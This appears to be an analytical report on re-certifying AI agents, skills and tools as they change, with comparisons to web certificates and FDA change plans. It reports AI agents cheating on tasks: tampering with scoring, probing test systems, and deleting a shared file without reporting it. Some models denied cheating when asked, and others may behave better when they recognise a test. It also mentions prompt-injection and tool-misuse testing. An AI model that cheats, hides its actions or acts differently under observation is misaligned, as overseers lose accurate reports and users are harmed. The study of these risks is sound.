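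Other counts from ClawHub depend just as much on a few busy attackers. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills, 247 of them from a single campaign against cryptocurrency owners. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand after scanning ClawHub and the 100 most-used skills on another site, but its reviewers did not have time to check everything their software flagged. It counted copies under different names separately, so the 76 may include repeats of the same attack.

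Marketplaces now scan their own skills, but the results are hard to compare. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the marketplaces' own scanners flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh, and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Either the skills differ greatly between marketplaces or some of the scanners raise many false alarms. A clean result therefore means little unless users know which scanner produced it.

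None of these studies shows how many skills were harmless at first and became harmful later. Pandey and colleagues, for example, examined only one version of each skill. The skills in the ClawHub campaign seem to have been harmful when uploaded, so a check before publication might have stopped them.

The same data do show how easily a safe skill could become harmful. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that relied on outside software, 2,830 did not specify an exact version of at least one component. If somebody publishes a harmful new version of such a component, the skill can start using it even if the skill's author changes nothing.

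## Certificates for whole AI agents

When a skill starts using a new version of somebody else's software, the agent that relies on the skill changes too, even if the company that runs the agent has touched nothing. Anyone who certifies a whole agent therefore has to decide which parts belong to it, and what happens to the certificate when one of them changes. The main attempt so far is AIUC-1, a certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). This American startup launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*

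### The parts of an agent

Suppose the calendar company now sells a scheduling agent that reads a customer's email, proposes times and books meetings. The company writes the agent's instructions, but other people control most of the rest.

| Part | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI company that supplies it | The supplier retires the old version in favour of a new one |
| Instructions | The calendar company or a customer's administrator | An administrator tells the agent to accept every invitation from a client |
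| Tools | Whoever runs each tool | A room-booking service adds a function that cancels other people's bookings |
| Memory | The agent, its users and anyone whose text it reads | The agent stores a false "preference" that it found in an email |
| Learned skills | The skill's author, or the agent if it writes its own | A skill starts using a new version of an outside program |
| Permissions | The customer's administrator or the user | A user lets the agent send email without asking |

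The people who supply an agent's parts often have no reason to tell one another about changes. A model supplier will probably announce that it is retiring a version, but the staff of a room-booking service may not know which agents use it. Memory is especially hard to certify because it changes with use. Two customers who install the same agent on Monday have slightly different agents by Friday, and no examiner can test the memory that a customer's agent will have in six months.

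AIUC's *Response to Consultation* gives a longer list, adding other agents that the agent can delegate to, the points where a person must approve an action, and spending limits. AIUC wrote it in July 2026 for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. AIUC argues that testing the model alone can't show whether the agent built on it is under proper control.

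A test of the whole agent goes out of date when the model changes. Suppose an examiner tests the scheduling agent in January, and the supplier retires the agent's model in April. The calendar company switches to the successor and changes nothing else. January's results now describe an agent that customers can no longer use, and the new model may follow the same instructions differently.

### What AIUC-1 examines

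The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, grouped under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Many concern documents and safeguards, such as a plan for handling a data leak or limits on which files the agent can open. Others require someone to attack the agent and see what it does.

An accredited audit firm checks the safeguards. AIUC runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate after reviewing all the material. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, which examines the software more directly than many SOC 2 examinations do. The process typically takes four to ten weeks, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

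According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the client's safeguards, then help close them, then test the agent, and the audit comes last. This is convenient for the client, but AIUC tests safeguards that its own staff helped design. The outside auditor is a partial check on this, though it needs AIUC's accreditation to do the work.

In the technical tests, AIUC tries to make the agent leak data, invent answers, misuse its tools or obey instructions hidden in a document. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports that its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) cautions that such totals include many variants of the same attack. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, but it is right that the number of tests matters less than whether they suit the agent. For example, a buyer could not learn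 whether the scheduling agent can be tricked into forwarding email from a thousand attempts to make a voice agent swear.

The certificate lasts 12 months, but according to Fin it stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months. The standard sets this interval for six kinds of test, including one on tool calls. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, the next test comes about six weeks after it on average, compared with six months under an annual audit. This is much better than most older schemes, although a company that updates its agent weekly would still make about 13 updates between tests.

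AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. Mindgard reports that the January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large set of controls for voice agents. Frequent revisions help the standard keep up with new attacks, but two current certificates can rest on different rules as a result. An examiner who certified a voice agent in December 2025 would have used the version without the new voice controls, and the certificate could run until December 2026. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that assessment records should identify the version of the criteria. Buyers of AIUC-1-certified agents should also ask which version the examiner used.

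### After a change or a failed test

AIUC-1 requires the company to decide which changes need formal approval, name somebody accountable for each kind and keep records. Its suggested list includes the choice of model, material changes to the agent's main instructions, and the addition or removal of safeguards. The company must also test such changes internally before releasing them. None of the 51 requirements suspends the certificate when the model changes or brings forward the next outside test. In April, then, a manager at the calendar company would approve the new model based on the company's own tests, and an outsider would not test it until the next quarterly date.

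This depends on the company noticing the change. The company decides on "model selection", but a supplier can alter a model months after the company selected it and keep the same name, which leaves the company with nothing to approve. Tools raise the same problem, and under the standard a company "may" monitor tool definitions for unauthorised changes but does not have to.

The standard also gives a 10% change in test performance as an example of one big enough to need approval. This threshold is loose for safety tests. If the scheduling agent resisted 99% of attacks in January and resists 91% in April, its score has fallen by less than 10%, but attacks now succeed nine times as often.

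AIUC's advice to banks is stricter. It recommends that a bank reassess an agent after any material change, such as a new model version, new permissions, changes to memory or newly discovered threats. The bank would identify and repeat the tests the change affects, and would reconsider using the agent at all if the change took it outside the limits the bank had approved. This is a sensible rule, and AIUC could apply it to its own certificates. The likely objection is that an outside test after every edited instruction would be expensive, and most edits are harmless.

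It is less clear what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test. The standard has companies set repair deadlines by severity and track the fixes, but it doesn't limit how long a repair can take. Mindgard said in mid-2026 that AIUC had not publicly documented a grace period or a repair procedure, and inferred that a failure would put the certificate at risk. Suppose a harmful change arrives the day after January's test, April's test catches it, and the repair takes 90 days, the average for the payment-card companies in Verizon's 2016 report. If AIUC left the certificate in place during the repair, customers would have used a faulty certified agent for about six months.

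ISO/IEC 42001 mostly avoids the problem because it certifies how an organisation manages AI, not any one agent. Auditors visit every year and cover different areas in rotation over three years, according to startiso's *Module 5*. At the end of that period, they typically trace 10 to 20 AI systems in detail and review how the organisation handled new language models, according to Sprinto's *ISO 42001 recertification*. After an update, the certificate is therefore still some evidence that the company has a procedure for updates, but not of what the updated agent does. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme uses a public registry, and a company can add its AIUC-1 certificate to its listing there. This makes the certificate easier to find, but the listing gives buyers no information about the latest version beyond what the certificate provides.

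### What a buyer can see

ElevenLabs was the first company to get an AIUC-1 certificate, according to Mindgard. Recraft (2025), which makes an AI image generator, announced its own certificate that December. Cisco and JPMorgan Chase contributed expertise to the standard, but that doesn't mean they have certified agents.

An image generator isn't obviously an agent. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. The vendor also chooses the auditor, as with SOC 2. A buyer should therefore ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Zeltser adds that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so the buyer must ask separately for the latest quarterly results. If the calendar company passed its audit in January but had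 poor quarterly results in April, a buyer who looked only at the certificate in May would not know.

Even with full results, the buyer would still have to do part of the work. AIUC itself told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificate doesn't show that an agent is suitably configured for a particular bank. The bank chooses many of the permissions and some of the instructions, and it may connect tools that the examiner never saw.

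Nobody seems to have published evidence that certified agents fail less often than similar agents without a certificate. Simply comparing the two groups could mislead in either direction. Edelman found that untrustworthy websites were more likely than others to buy a TRUSTe seal, and the same could happen with agent certificates. Or the first companies to seek AIUC-1 may be unusually careful ones whose agents would have done well anyway. A better study would take agents from companies that all wanted the certificate, put half of them through the process first, and then give every agent tests that AIUC did not design.

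### A certifier that sells insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. ElevenLabs says its certification made it possible to insure its voice agents. The security researcher Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that AIUC's combination of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous.

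AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes a loss. TRUSTe had no such reason. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues more generally that letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest, whereas insurers have their own capital at stake when they assess a risk.

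That argument is weaker for AIUC than for an ordinary insurer. Mindgard, citing media reports, says AIUC is not a licensed insurance carrier. It designs the policies, sets the prices and earns commission, while a partner such as Beazley pays the claims. Part of the commission may depend on the size of the claims. As a hypothetical example, if AIUC earned a 15% commission on a $100,000 premium and the agent then caused a $1 million loss, the partner would pay the $1 million, while AIUC would keep its $15,000 and might lose a later bonus. AIUC could also lose the partner if such losses kept happening, which is probably the stronger incentive.

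The insurance is also optional. When a client buys only the certificate, AIUC collects its fee and has no claims to pay, much like TRUSTe. And insurance gives insurers a reason to prevent only the losses they cover. If the scheduling agent leaked appointments and nobody traced the leak, there would be no claim, however many people it harmed.

Still, AIUC's insurance business could produce evidence that the other schemes lack, because an insurer has to record which agents caused losses and how large the losses were. After some years, those records could show whether agents with good test results lead to fewer claims. They would be much more useful if AIUC and its partners published them. AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in outside assessment and warns that relying on a few assessors could create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC tests most of the market with the same library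 of attacks, none of those agents will have been tested against attacks the library lacks.

### How much behaviour differs between models

Replacing the model matters more to a certificate because the leading models behave differently. In early December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%.

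Cheating here means taking a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as tampering with the program that scores the work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The scheduling agent could similarly cancel a colleague's meeting to make room for its user's.

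Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, ran each variant five times and averaged the results over the scenarios. It keeps the test material private so that it doesn't end up in models' training data. Twenty-five scenarios is a small sample, and repeated runs may add little because all five runs of a scenario may go the same way. A model that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the others would score exactly 8.0%, so the difference between 0.8% and 8.0% could depend on a couple of scenarios. The difference between 8.0% and 62.8% is much too large to be explained that way. Chance would very rarely produce it, even if each model had effectively had only 25 independent trials.

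The figures show what could happen if a company moved its agent to a different model, perhaps to save money. They don't show the effect of a routine update, because the two Gemini models are not an old and a new version of the same product. Switching from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash would multiply the cheating rate in these scenarios by almost eight, and the opposite switch would cut it by 87%. In both cases the old test results would be badly wrong. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports the view that such behaviour is a warning about higher-stakes work. That seems likely, but the effect in a real office could be much larger or smaller.

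Changing only the instructions can also change an agent's behaviour substantially. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, models cheated in 33.0% of attempts, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. When the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test's own computer systems.

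The models and exercises were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that instructions affect cheating. An administrator who shortened an agent's instructions to make it faster could undo a safeguard without realising it. Four models cheated more under the strict instructions, but that finding is less secure. The 1,518 recorded attempts amount to one per model for each exercise and set of instructions, so one more case of cheating would raise a model's rate by more than four percentage points.

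A test can also overrate an agent. Under the study's ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A certifier who checked only whether the agent finished its tasks would have counted the exercises passed by cheating as successes. These were hacking exercises, and models may take shortcuts more often in them than in tasks like booking meetings.

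### When the model recognises a test

All these tests rely on an agent behaving the same way in a test as it does at work. But a capable model may notice that it is in a test, perhaps because the customers have names like "Jane Doe" or the mailbox contains only the ten messages needed for the task. AI developers have reported signs of this "evaluation awareness" in several earlier models. A low score, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on Gray Swan's test, may accurately reflect that the model cheats less, but the score alone can't rule out that the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

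Evaluation awareness can make a retest misleading even if the tester does everything else right. Suppose the scheduling agent cheats on 20% of its ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 25% of the tests, the measured rate is 15%. The supplier then replaces the model with one that cheats just as often on ordinary tasks but recognises 75% of the tests. The measured rate falls to 5%, and the calendar company can report that cheating is down by two thirds since the last quarter, although the agent still cheats on 20% of its customers' tasks.

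The "Chameleon" phone apps also behaved well in front of reviewers, but their developers had designed them to. An agent can do this without anyone intending it, so the calendar company may be as misled as its customers. Testing every week instead of every quarter wouldn't help, because each test would have the same bias.

The problem is less serious in tests that use hidden instructions than in tests for cheating. If an agent recognises hidden instructions in an email as an attack and ignores them, it has done what it should, even if it also suspects a test. But it may learn to spot the attacks that testers like to use and still fall for one that looks like a normal message from a colleague. In a test for cheating, recognising the test is not part of the right behaviour, since an honest agent should do an ordinary task properly whether or not anybody is watching.

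Private test material, like Gray Swan's, prevents a model from memorising the answers but doesn't stop it from detecting that a situation is artificial. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC tests agents in production, which should remove some of the clues. Auditors could also examine records of real work. AIUC-1 already requires companies to log what their agents do, and an auditor could check a random sample for deleted files, unauthorised messages and unreported mistakes. Customers might object to strangers reading about their appointments, so the auditor would need their permission or a way to remove private details.

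Asking the agent what it did is a poor substitute. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on hacking tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. AIUC likewise advises banks to rely on records of an agent's actions rather than its account of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took. But records of real work cover only situations that customers have already encountered. An auditor still has to stage a rare and dangerous request to learn how the scheduling agent would react to one, and the model may notice that the request is staged.

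## Web certificates and medical software built for change

AIUC-1 requires a new technical test of an agent every three months. From March 2029, the certificate that lets a browser connect securely to a website will last only 47 days at most.

A web certificate is an issuer's statement that whoever holds a particular cryptographic key controls a particular domain name, such as the calendar company's. When a browser connects, the server shows the certificate and proves that it holds the key. The browser accepts the certificate if it trusts the issuer and the expiry date hasn't passed. Browser makers decide which issuers to trust. A trusted issuer can vouch for almost any domain, so a careless one can endanger sites that have never dealt with it.

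### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate issuer that secured many of the Dutch government's websites. An outside auditor had certified it against a European standard for issuers. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke in and created more than 500 false certificates, including one, dated July 10, for Google's sites. Somebody used the Google certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all Iranian, from which browsers had encountered it.

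DigiNotar noticed the break-in on July 19. It revoked the false certificates it found but missed the Google one. It did not disclose the attack, which became public only on August 28, when an Iranian user asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome. The warning appeared because Chrome had a built-in list of the issuers allowed to certify Google's own sites, a protection that few other sites had. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it went bankrupt in September.

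Fox-IT found outdated software on DigiNotar's public web servers and a weak password that gave access to all the machines that issued certificates. Software can become outdated after an audit, but the shared password was more likely part of a design that the auditor should have questioned. So the audit certificate may have been partly out of date and partly wrong from the start.

### Public logs of certificates

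Google had no way to see that a company it did not use had issued a certificate in its name. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An issuer submits each certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within a day. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack these promises. Anyone can search the logs, and a company can use software to monitor them for certificates issued in its name.

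A log's operator can add entries but can't remove them without detection. The operator regularly publishes a short fingerprint calculated from all the log's entries, and deleting or altering an old entry would make the next fingerprint inconsistent with earlier ones.

Under today's rules, the intruder at DigiNotar would have had to log the false Google certificate or see Chrome reject it. Google could then have found it in about a day instead of 49 days. But logs only help domain owners who watch them, and they don't stop anyone from using a false certificate before the owner finds it.

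### Why revocation is unreliable

Once somebody spots a bad certificate, the issuer can revoke it, and in some cases, such as a stolen key, must do so within 24 hours. The browser then has to detect the revocation, either by downloading a list of revoked certificates or by querying the issuer about each one. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), a proposal from the body in which issuers and browser makers agree on rules, explains that one page may need dozens of these queries, which can be slow or go unanswered. It adds that issuers don't always revoke certificates on time, even when they know exactly which ones to revoke.

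When a browser asks whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no answer, it has usually accepted the certificate, because otherwise a fault at one issuer would make thousands of legitimate sites unreachable. But an attacker who can impersonate a website can often block the query too. An expiry date doesn't depend on a query, since the browser needs only the certificate and a clock to enforce it.

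### From 398 days to 47

The ballot describes certificates as "representations of a point in time state of reality", which become less reliable with age. For example, if the calendar company sells its domain, it may still hold a valid certificate and key for it, and could use them to impersonate the new owner until the certificate expires.

Apple proposed the ballot, and voting closed on April 11, 2025. Of the 30 issuers that voted, 25 were in favour, 5 abstained and none opposed it. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* (Davidson, 2025) nevertheless calls the debate "hotly contested". A similar proposal had failed in 2019, after which Apple announced that its software would reject new certificates lasting more than 398 days. Browser makers can impose a limit whatever the vote, because a certificate is useless to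 issuers if browsers refuse it.

PKI Solutions' *CA/Browser Forum Certificate Validity Updates 2025* (2025) lists the steps in the Forum's requirements:

| Date of issue | Longest lifetime | Renewals needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 |

The 200-day limit is now in force. Stanford University told its staff that the limit doesn't affect older certificates, so a few 398-day ones will remain valid until April 2027. The issuer DigiCert sets its maximum certificate lifetime one day below each limit and will move to 99 days on March 1, 2027.

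The ballot also shortens the time for which an issuer can reuse an old check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. This matters as much as the certificate's lifetime because the two periods add up. Under the old rules, an issuer could use a 398-day-old check to issue a certificate that lasted another 398 days, so the evidence could be 796 days old when the certificate expired. In 2029 the maximum will be 57 days.

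Short lifetimes also help when researchers discover a weakness in a type of key, as they did with ROCA. Every certificate with an affected key would expire within 47 days, even if nobody had a list of them. This works only if the replacement certificate uses a new key made by repaired software, because renewing a certificate doesn't fix the software that made the key.

Short certificate lifetimes are less useful against an attack in progress. The false Google certificate was due to last two years. With a 47-day limit, it would have expired on August 26, 2011, two days before the Iranian user reported it but after the attackers had been using it for weeks.

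### Automating a narrow check

Suppose a company has 1,000 certificates and each renewal takes an employee an hour. Renewals would take about 900 hours a year with 398-day certificates and about 7,800 hours, or more than four full-time jobs, with 47-day certificates. Any forgotten renewal takes a website offline.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer that opened to the public in 2015, showed that this work could be automated. Its certificates were free and lasted 90 days, and software on the website's server renewed them. The software requests a certificate, and the issuer replies with a random code. The software places the code at an agreed address on the website, and the issuer checks that it is there before issuing the certificate. The exchange can take seconds. Other issuers adopted the same method, so the Forum knew the tools existed when it voted for a 47-day limit in 2025. Devices and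 older systems that can't run such software will have the most trouble.

This automation is possible because the claim is narrow. Software only has to check whether the code is there, and no reviewer has to judge whether the website is trustworthy. A fraudster who registers a name that resembles a bank's can get an accurate certificate for it, because the fraudster does control that name. An attacker who takes over a real domain can also pass the check, and can pass it again at every renewal.

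Users have often read more into a certificate than it claims. Chrome used to show a padlock beside the address of a secure site, and Google replaced it in 2023 because many people took it to mean that the site was trustworthy. Checking the certificate's claim every 47 days will keep it accurate, but the claim still won't cover whether the site is trustworthy.

### Approving changes to medical software in advance

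The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to judge a much broader claim, that a medical device is reasonably safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant change normally requires a new submission. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the FDA took a median of 162 days to authorise the AI devices it cleared in 2024. At that rate, a company that retrained its model every quarter would finish the next version before the FDA had cleared the last one, though some changes to existing devices go through a quicker route.

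Congress offered a way around this in December 2022. A maker can now include a predetermined change control plan when it applies for authorisation. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can later carry out the changes in it without a new submission. The idea resembles the European procedure in which a laboratory evaluates a vendor's process for making patches. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for three things:

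1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. The method for developing, testing and releasing each change, with the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will limit the risks.

The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance recommends limiting a plan to a few specific changes that the maker can test. These must stay within the device's intended use, and may include retraining a model on new data, supporting new equipment, or improving results for a particular group of patients. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from an authorised plan generally breaks the law and risks having its product seized.

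### An X-ray reader on new machines

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software reads chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. If a tube seems to be in the wrong place, the software moves the X-ray up the radiologist's queue. The maker has tested it only with certain X-ray machines. The maker plans to retrain the model to catch more misplaced tubes, and also plans to support more machines.

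The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the software catches 85% of misplaced tubes and the plan sets a target of 90%. The maker collects new X-rays as the plan prescribes and sets some aside for testing, ideally from hospitals that supplied none of the training images. It retrains the model and tests it on the images it set aside. It also checks that results on the new machines are statistically equivalent to those on the old ones. If the model passes, the maker updates the label, records the change and releases the new version.

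The plan should also specify the size of the test. With 200 X-rays of misplaced tubes, a measured rate of 90% could reflect a true rate from about 85% to 93%, so the new model might be no better than the old one.

Now suppose the maker uses the same images to train the model to recognise a collapsed lung, and the new function works as well as the original. The maker still needs a new submission, because the FDA has never reviewed how the maker would test this function or what might happen if radiologists relied on it.

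A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the maker changes the test. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, but the company can't use the reference standard named in its plan and substitutes another. It must make a new submission for this change too. Otherwise, a maker whose model failed the planned test could look for one that it passed.

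The baseline also matters. In the FDA's example of a patient monitor, the maker compares the retrained model with the original device. If it compared each version only with the one before, and tolerated a loss of one percentage point each time, five updates could make the device five points worse without failing a test. When a maker seeks clearance for a later product by comparing it with such a device, the law similarly requires it to use the version from before the planned changes.

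*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers working under a plan updated Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original. The developers also kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version performed no worse than the previous one for any subgroup of patients.

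### How many devices have a plan

Few makers use these plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) counted 43 plans among 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. These figures come from Eglovitch's (2026) article about the study, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Almarie and colleagues found 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%.

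The two counts are hard to reconcile. If both were right, there would have been only 15 plans in the rest of the three-year period. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023, which explains a low number that year, but there would also have to have been very few in 2025. It seems more likely that the teams counted devices or plans differently. By either count, most new AI devices don't have a plan.

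Almarie and colleagues found 28 plans among 168 devices. Radiology had 15 of the plans but 125 of the devices, so 12% of its devices had a plan, compared with 30% in other fields. It is less clear how often plans cover retraining, new scanners or particular patients, partly because about a tenth of the plans in Dabek and colleagues' study had no public list of changes. Only 72% disclosed all four elements the team looked for: the changes, the method, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

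Among devices with a plan for notifying users, 70% would use the label or instructions and 33% would use a notice in the software. A radiologist who has read the instructions once is unlikely to read them again months later, so a software notice is probably the better way to reach users.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity, but some makers may not intend to retrain their models. Low use also leaves little experience from which to judge whether devices stay safe after several updates under a plan.

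### What happens after release

A plan governs changes that the maker chooses to make, but a model can also get worse without being changed, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating older patients. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will monitor performance and whether they can return to an earlier version. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) object in *AEGIS* that neither American nor European rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a return to the old version, or how bad the results must be.

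The FDA's database of adverse events is a poor substitute for monitoring. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, by Babic and colleagues, examined 943 reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the system was inadequate for assessing their safety. Each report describes a particular event, and gradual decline doesn't count as a reportable event. If the X-ray software went from catching 90% of misplaced tubes to 80%, it would miss twice as many, but each miss would look like the errors it had always made.

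Afdideh and colleagues tested a program that compares new patients' data with data from the hospital where a model was trained. They used records from two hospitals to check whether it could detect a switch from one to the other. In batches of at least 500 patients, it detected the switch every time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 batches from the original hospital. A false-alarm rate of about 3%, or one or two a year with weekly checks, could produce the same result. A ward that admits ten patients a day would need 50 days to collect a batch of 500. The program detects only differences in patients' data, which don't show whether the model's advice has become worse.

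Regulators are still working on this. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international group of regulators has finalised principles for change plans. The EU's AI Act also recognises changes a maker has planned in advance, but Afdideh and colleagues say the EU has no direct equivalent of the American procedure.

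### Repeated checks and agreed rules

Checking who controls a domain takes seconds, costs almost nothing and gives a yes-or-no answer, so issuers can cope with change by repeating the check. Testing the X-ray software takes hundreds of images labelled by doctors, and the result depends on the patients and machines the images came from. Repeating such a test every 47 days for each of the more than 1,500 AI devices listed by the FDA would be very expensive. Instead, the FDA approves the rules a maker will use to judge its own changes.

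That makes updates faster but the checks on them less independent. An outside issuer checks the domain at or shortly before every renewal, whereas the device maker runs the tests in its plan itself. The FDA doesn't intend to re-review changes that followed the plan, even when the maker next applies for authorisation. An outside examiner has therefore approved the original device and the rules for changing it, but the maker's statement that a new version passed is only what ISO/IEC calls a declaration.

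## How continuous re-verification of tools and agents could work

A re-verification scheme for AI agents would probably need both quick, frequent automated checks and rules, agreed in advance, for judging bigger changes. A program can detect a reworded tool description in a second, but testing how an agent behaves with a new tool can take thousands of runs.

Suppose a company sells an email agent that reads a customer's messages, drafts replies and uses another company's calendar tool to look up free times. In January, when the calendar tool can only read appointments, a certifier confirms that the agent sends nothing without the customer's approval. In March, the calendar company adds a function that sends invitations. The email company has changed nothing, but its agent can now write to strangers without the customer's approval, because the approval step covers only emails.

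### Recording what was certified

To notice the new function, somebody needs an exact record of what the certifier examined in January.

| Part | What the certifier records | How a later change could show |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's exact version name | The supplier announces it, or the model answers the same requests differently |
| Instructions | A fingerprint of the text | The fingerprint no longer matches |
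| Tool definitions | The full text and its fingerprint | The fingerprint no longer matches |
| Code | A fingerprint of each program | The fingerprint no longer matches, if the checker can get the program |
| Permissions | What the email and calendar providers allow | A provider's list of permissions grows |
| Owner | The company behind each part and the address of its server | A new name or address appears |

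These fingerprints work like the ones in the web certificate logs. Changing a single letter of a file changes its fingerprint, so a checker can compare thousands of tools quickly. The comparison doesn't show whether a change matters.

Signatures would make the record harder to evade. Under *ETDI* (2025), a proposed extension to MCP, the calendar company would sign each tool definition with its private key. Any change to the tool's function, input format or permissions would require a new signed version and the user's approval again. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a registry that would hold the companies' public keys, the signed definitions and a log of changes for auditors.

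If that log were public, it could work like the logs of web certificates. Agents would refuse any definition that wasn't in it, so the calendar company would have to log both definitions if it wanted to show one to reviewers and another to a chosen victim. But a signature proves only who wrote a definition, and a dishonest company can sign a false one.

Most of this has only been proposed. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) notes that a proposal to make MCP servers publish a fingerprint for every tool was still open on May 1, 2026. The standard's July revision helps a little because a server's list of tools no longer varies from one connection to another (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An outside checker should therefore see the same list as the customer's agent, although a dishonest server could ignore that rule.

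Developers of agent software don't have to wait for the standard. Kraishan suggests that the software record each server's address and each package's fingerprint at first use, and warn the user if either changes. This takes little effort and would detect a tool that moves to a new host, but if the tool was already harmful at first use, the software would treat the harmful version as normal.

### Proving what a hosted service runs

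Comparing definitions would reveal the invitation function, but it wouldn't reveal that the server had started copying appointments to an advertiser. Hardware attestation could partly solve this problem. A chip in the calendar company's server takes a fingerprint of the program as it loads and signs it with a key that the chip's maker vouches for. Before sending any appointments, the agent's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the certificate. If the company has changed the program, the agent can refuse to connect.

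A matching fingerprint proves that the program is the one the certifier examined, but not that the program is harmless. The certifier must first read the code, which many companies won't want to show. An approved program can also change its behaviour because of data it loads later, as CrowdStrike's did when it received a faulty file.

The best defense is to limit what the approved program can reach. If the attested setup lets the calendar tool contact only the calendar provider, the tool can't send appointments to an advertiser's server, whatever data it loads. It could still do harm through permitted routes, for example by putting private details into an invitation that the provider then delivers.

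### How often to check

Suppose changes arrive at random, at an average of λ a week, and a checker looks every T weeks. The chance that nothing has changed t weeks after a check is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of the time during which users run the version that the checker last verified:

(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, give this formula for search engines, which keep copies of web pages that change without notice. The same arithmetic applies to certificates:

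| Time between checks | Verified share with one change a week | Verified share with one change a month |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 2% | 8% |
| Three months | 8% | 32% |
| A month | 23% | 63% |
| A week | 63% | 89% |
| A day | 93% | 98% |

If an agent changes once a week, moving from annual to quarterly checks raises the share of versions that are verified only from 2% to 8%. So a quarterly retest like AIUC-1's provides little evidence about the exact version a customer is running, unless the agent rarely changes.

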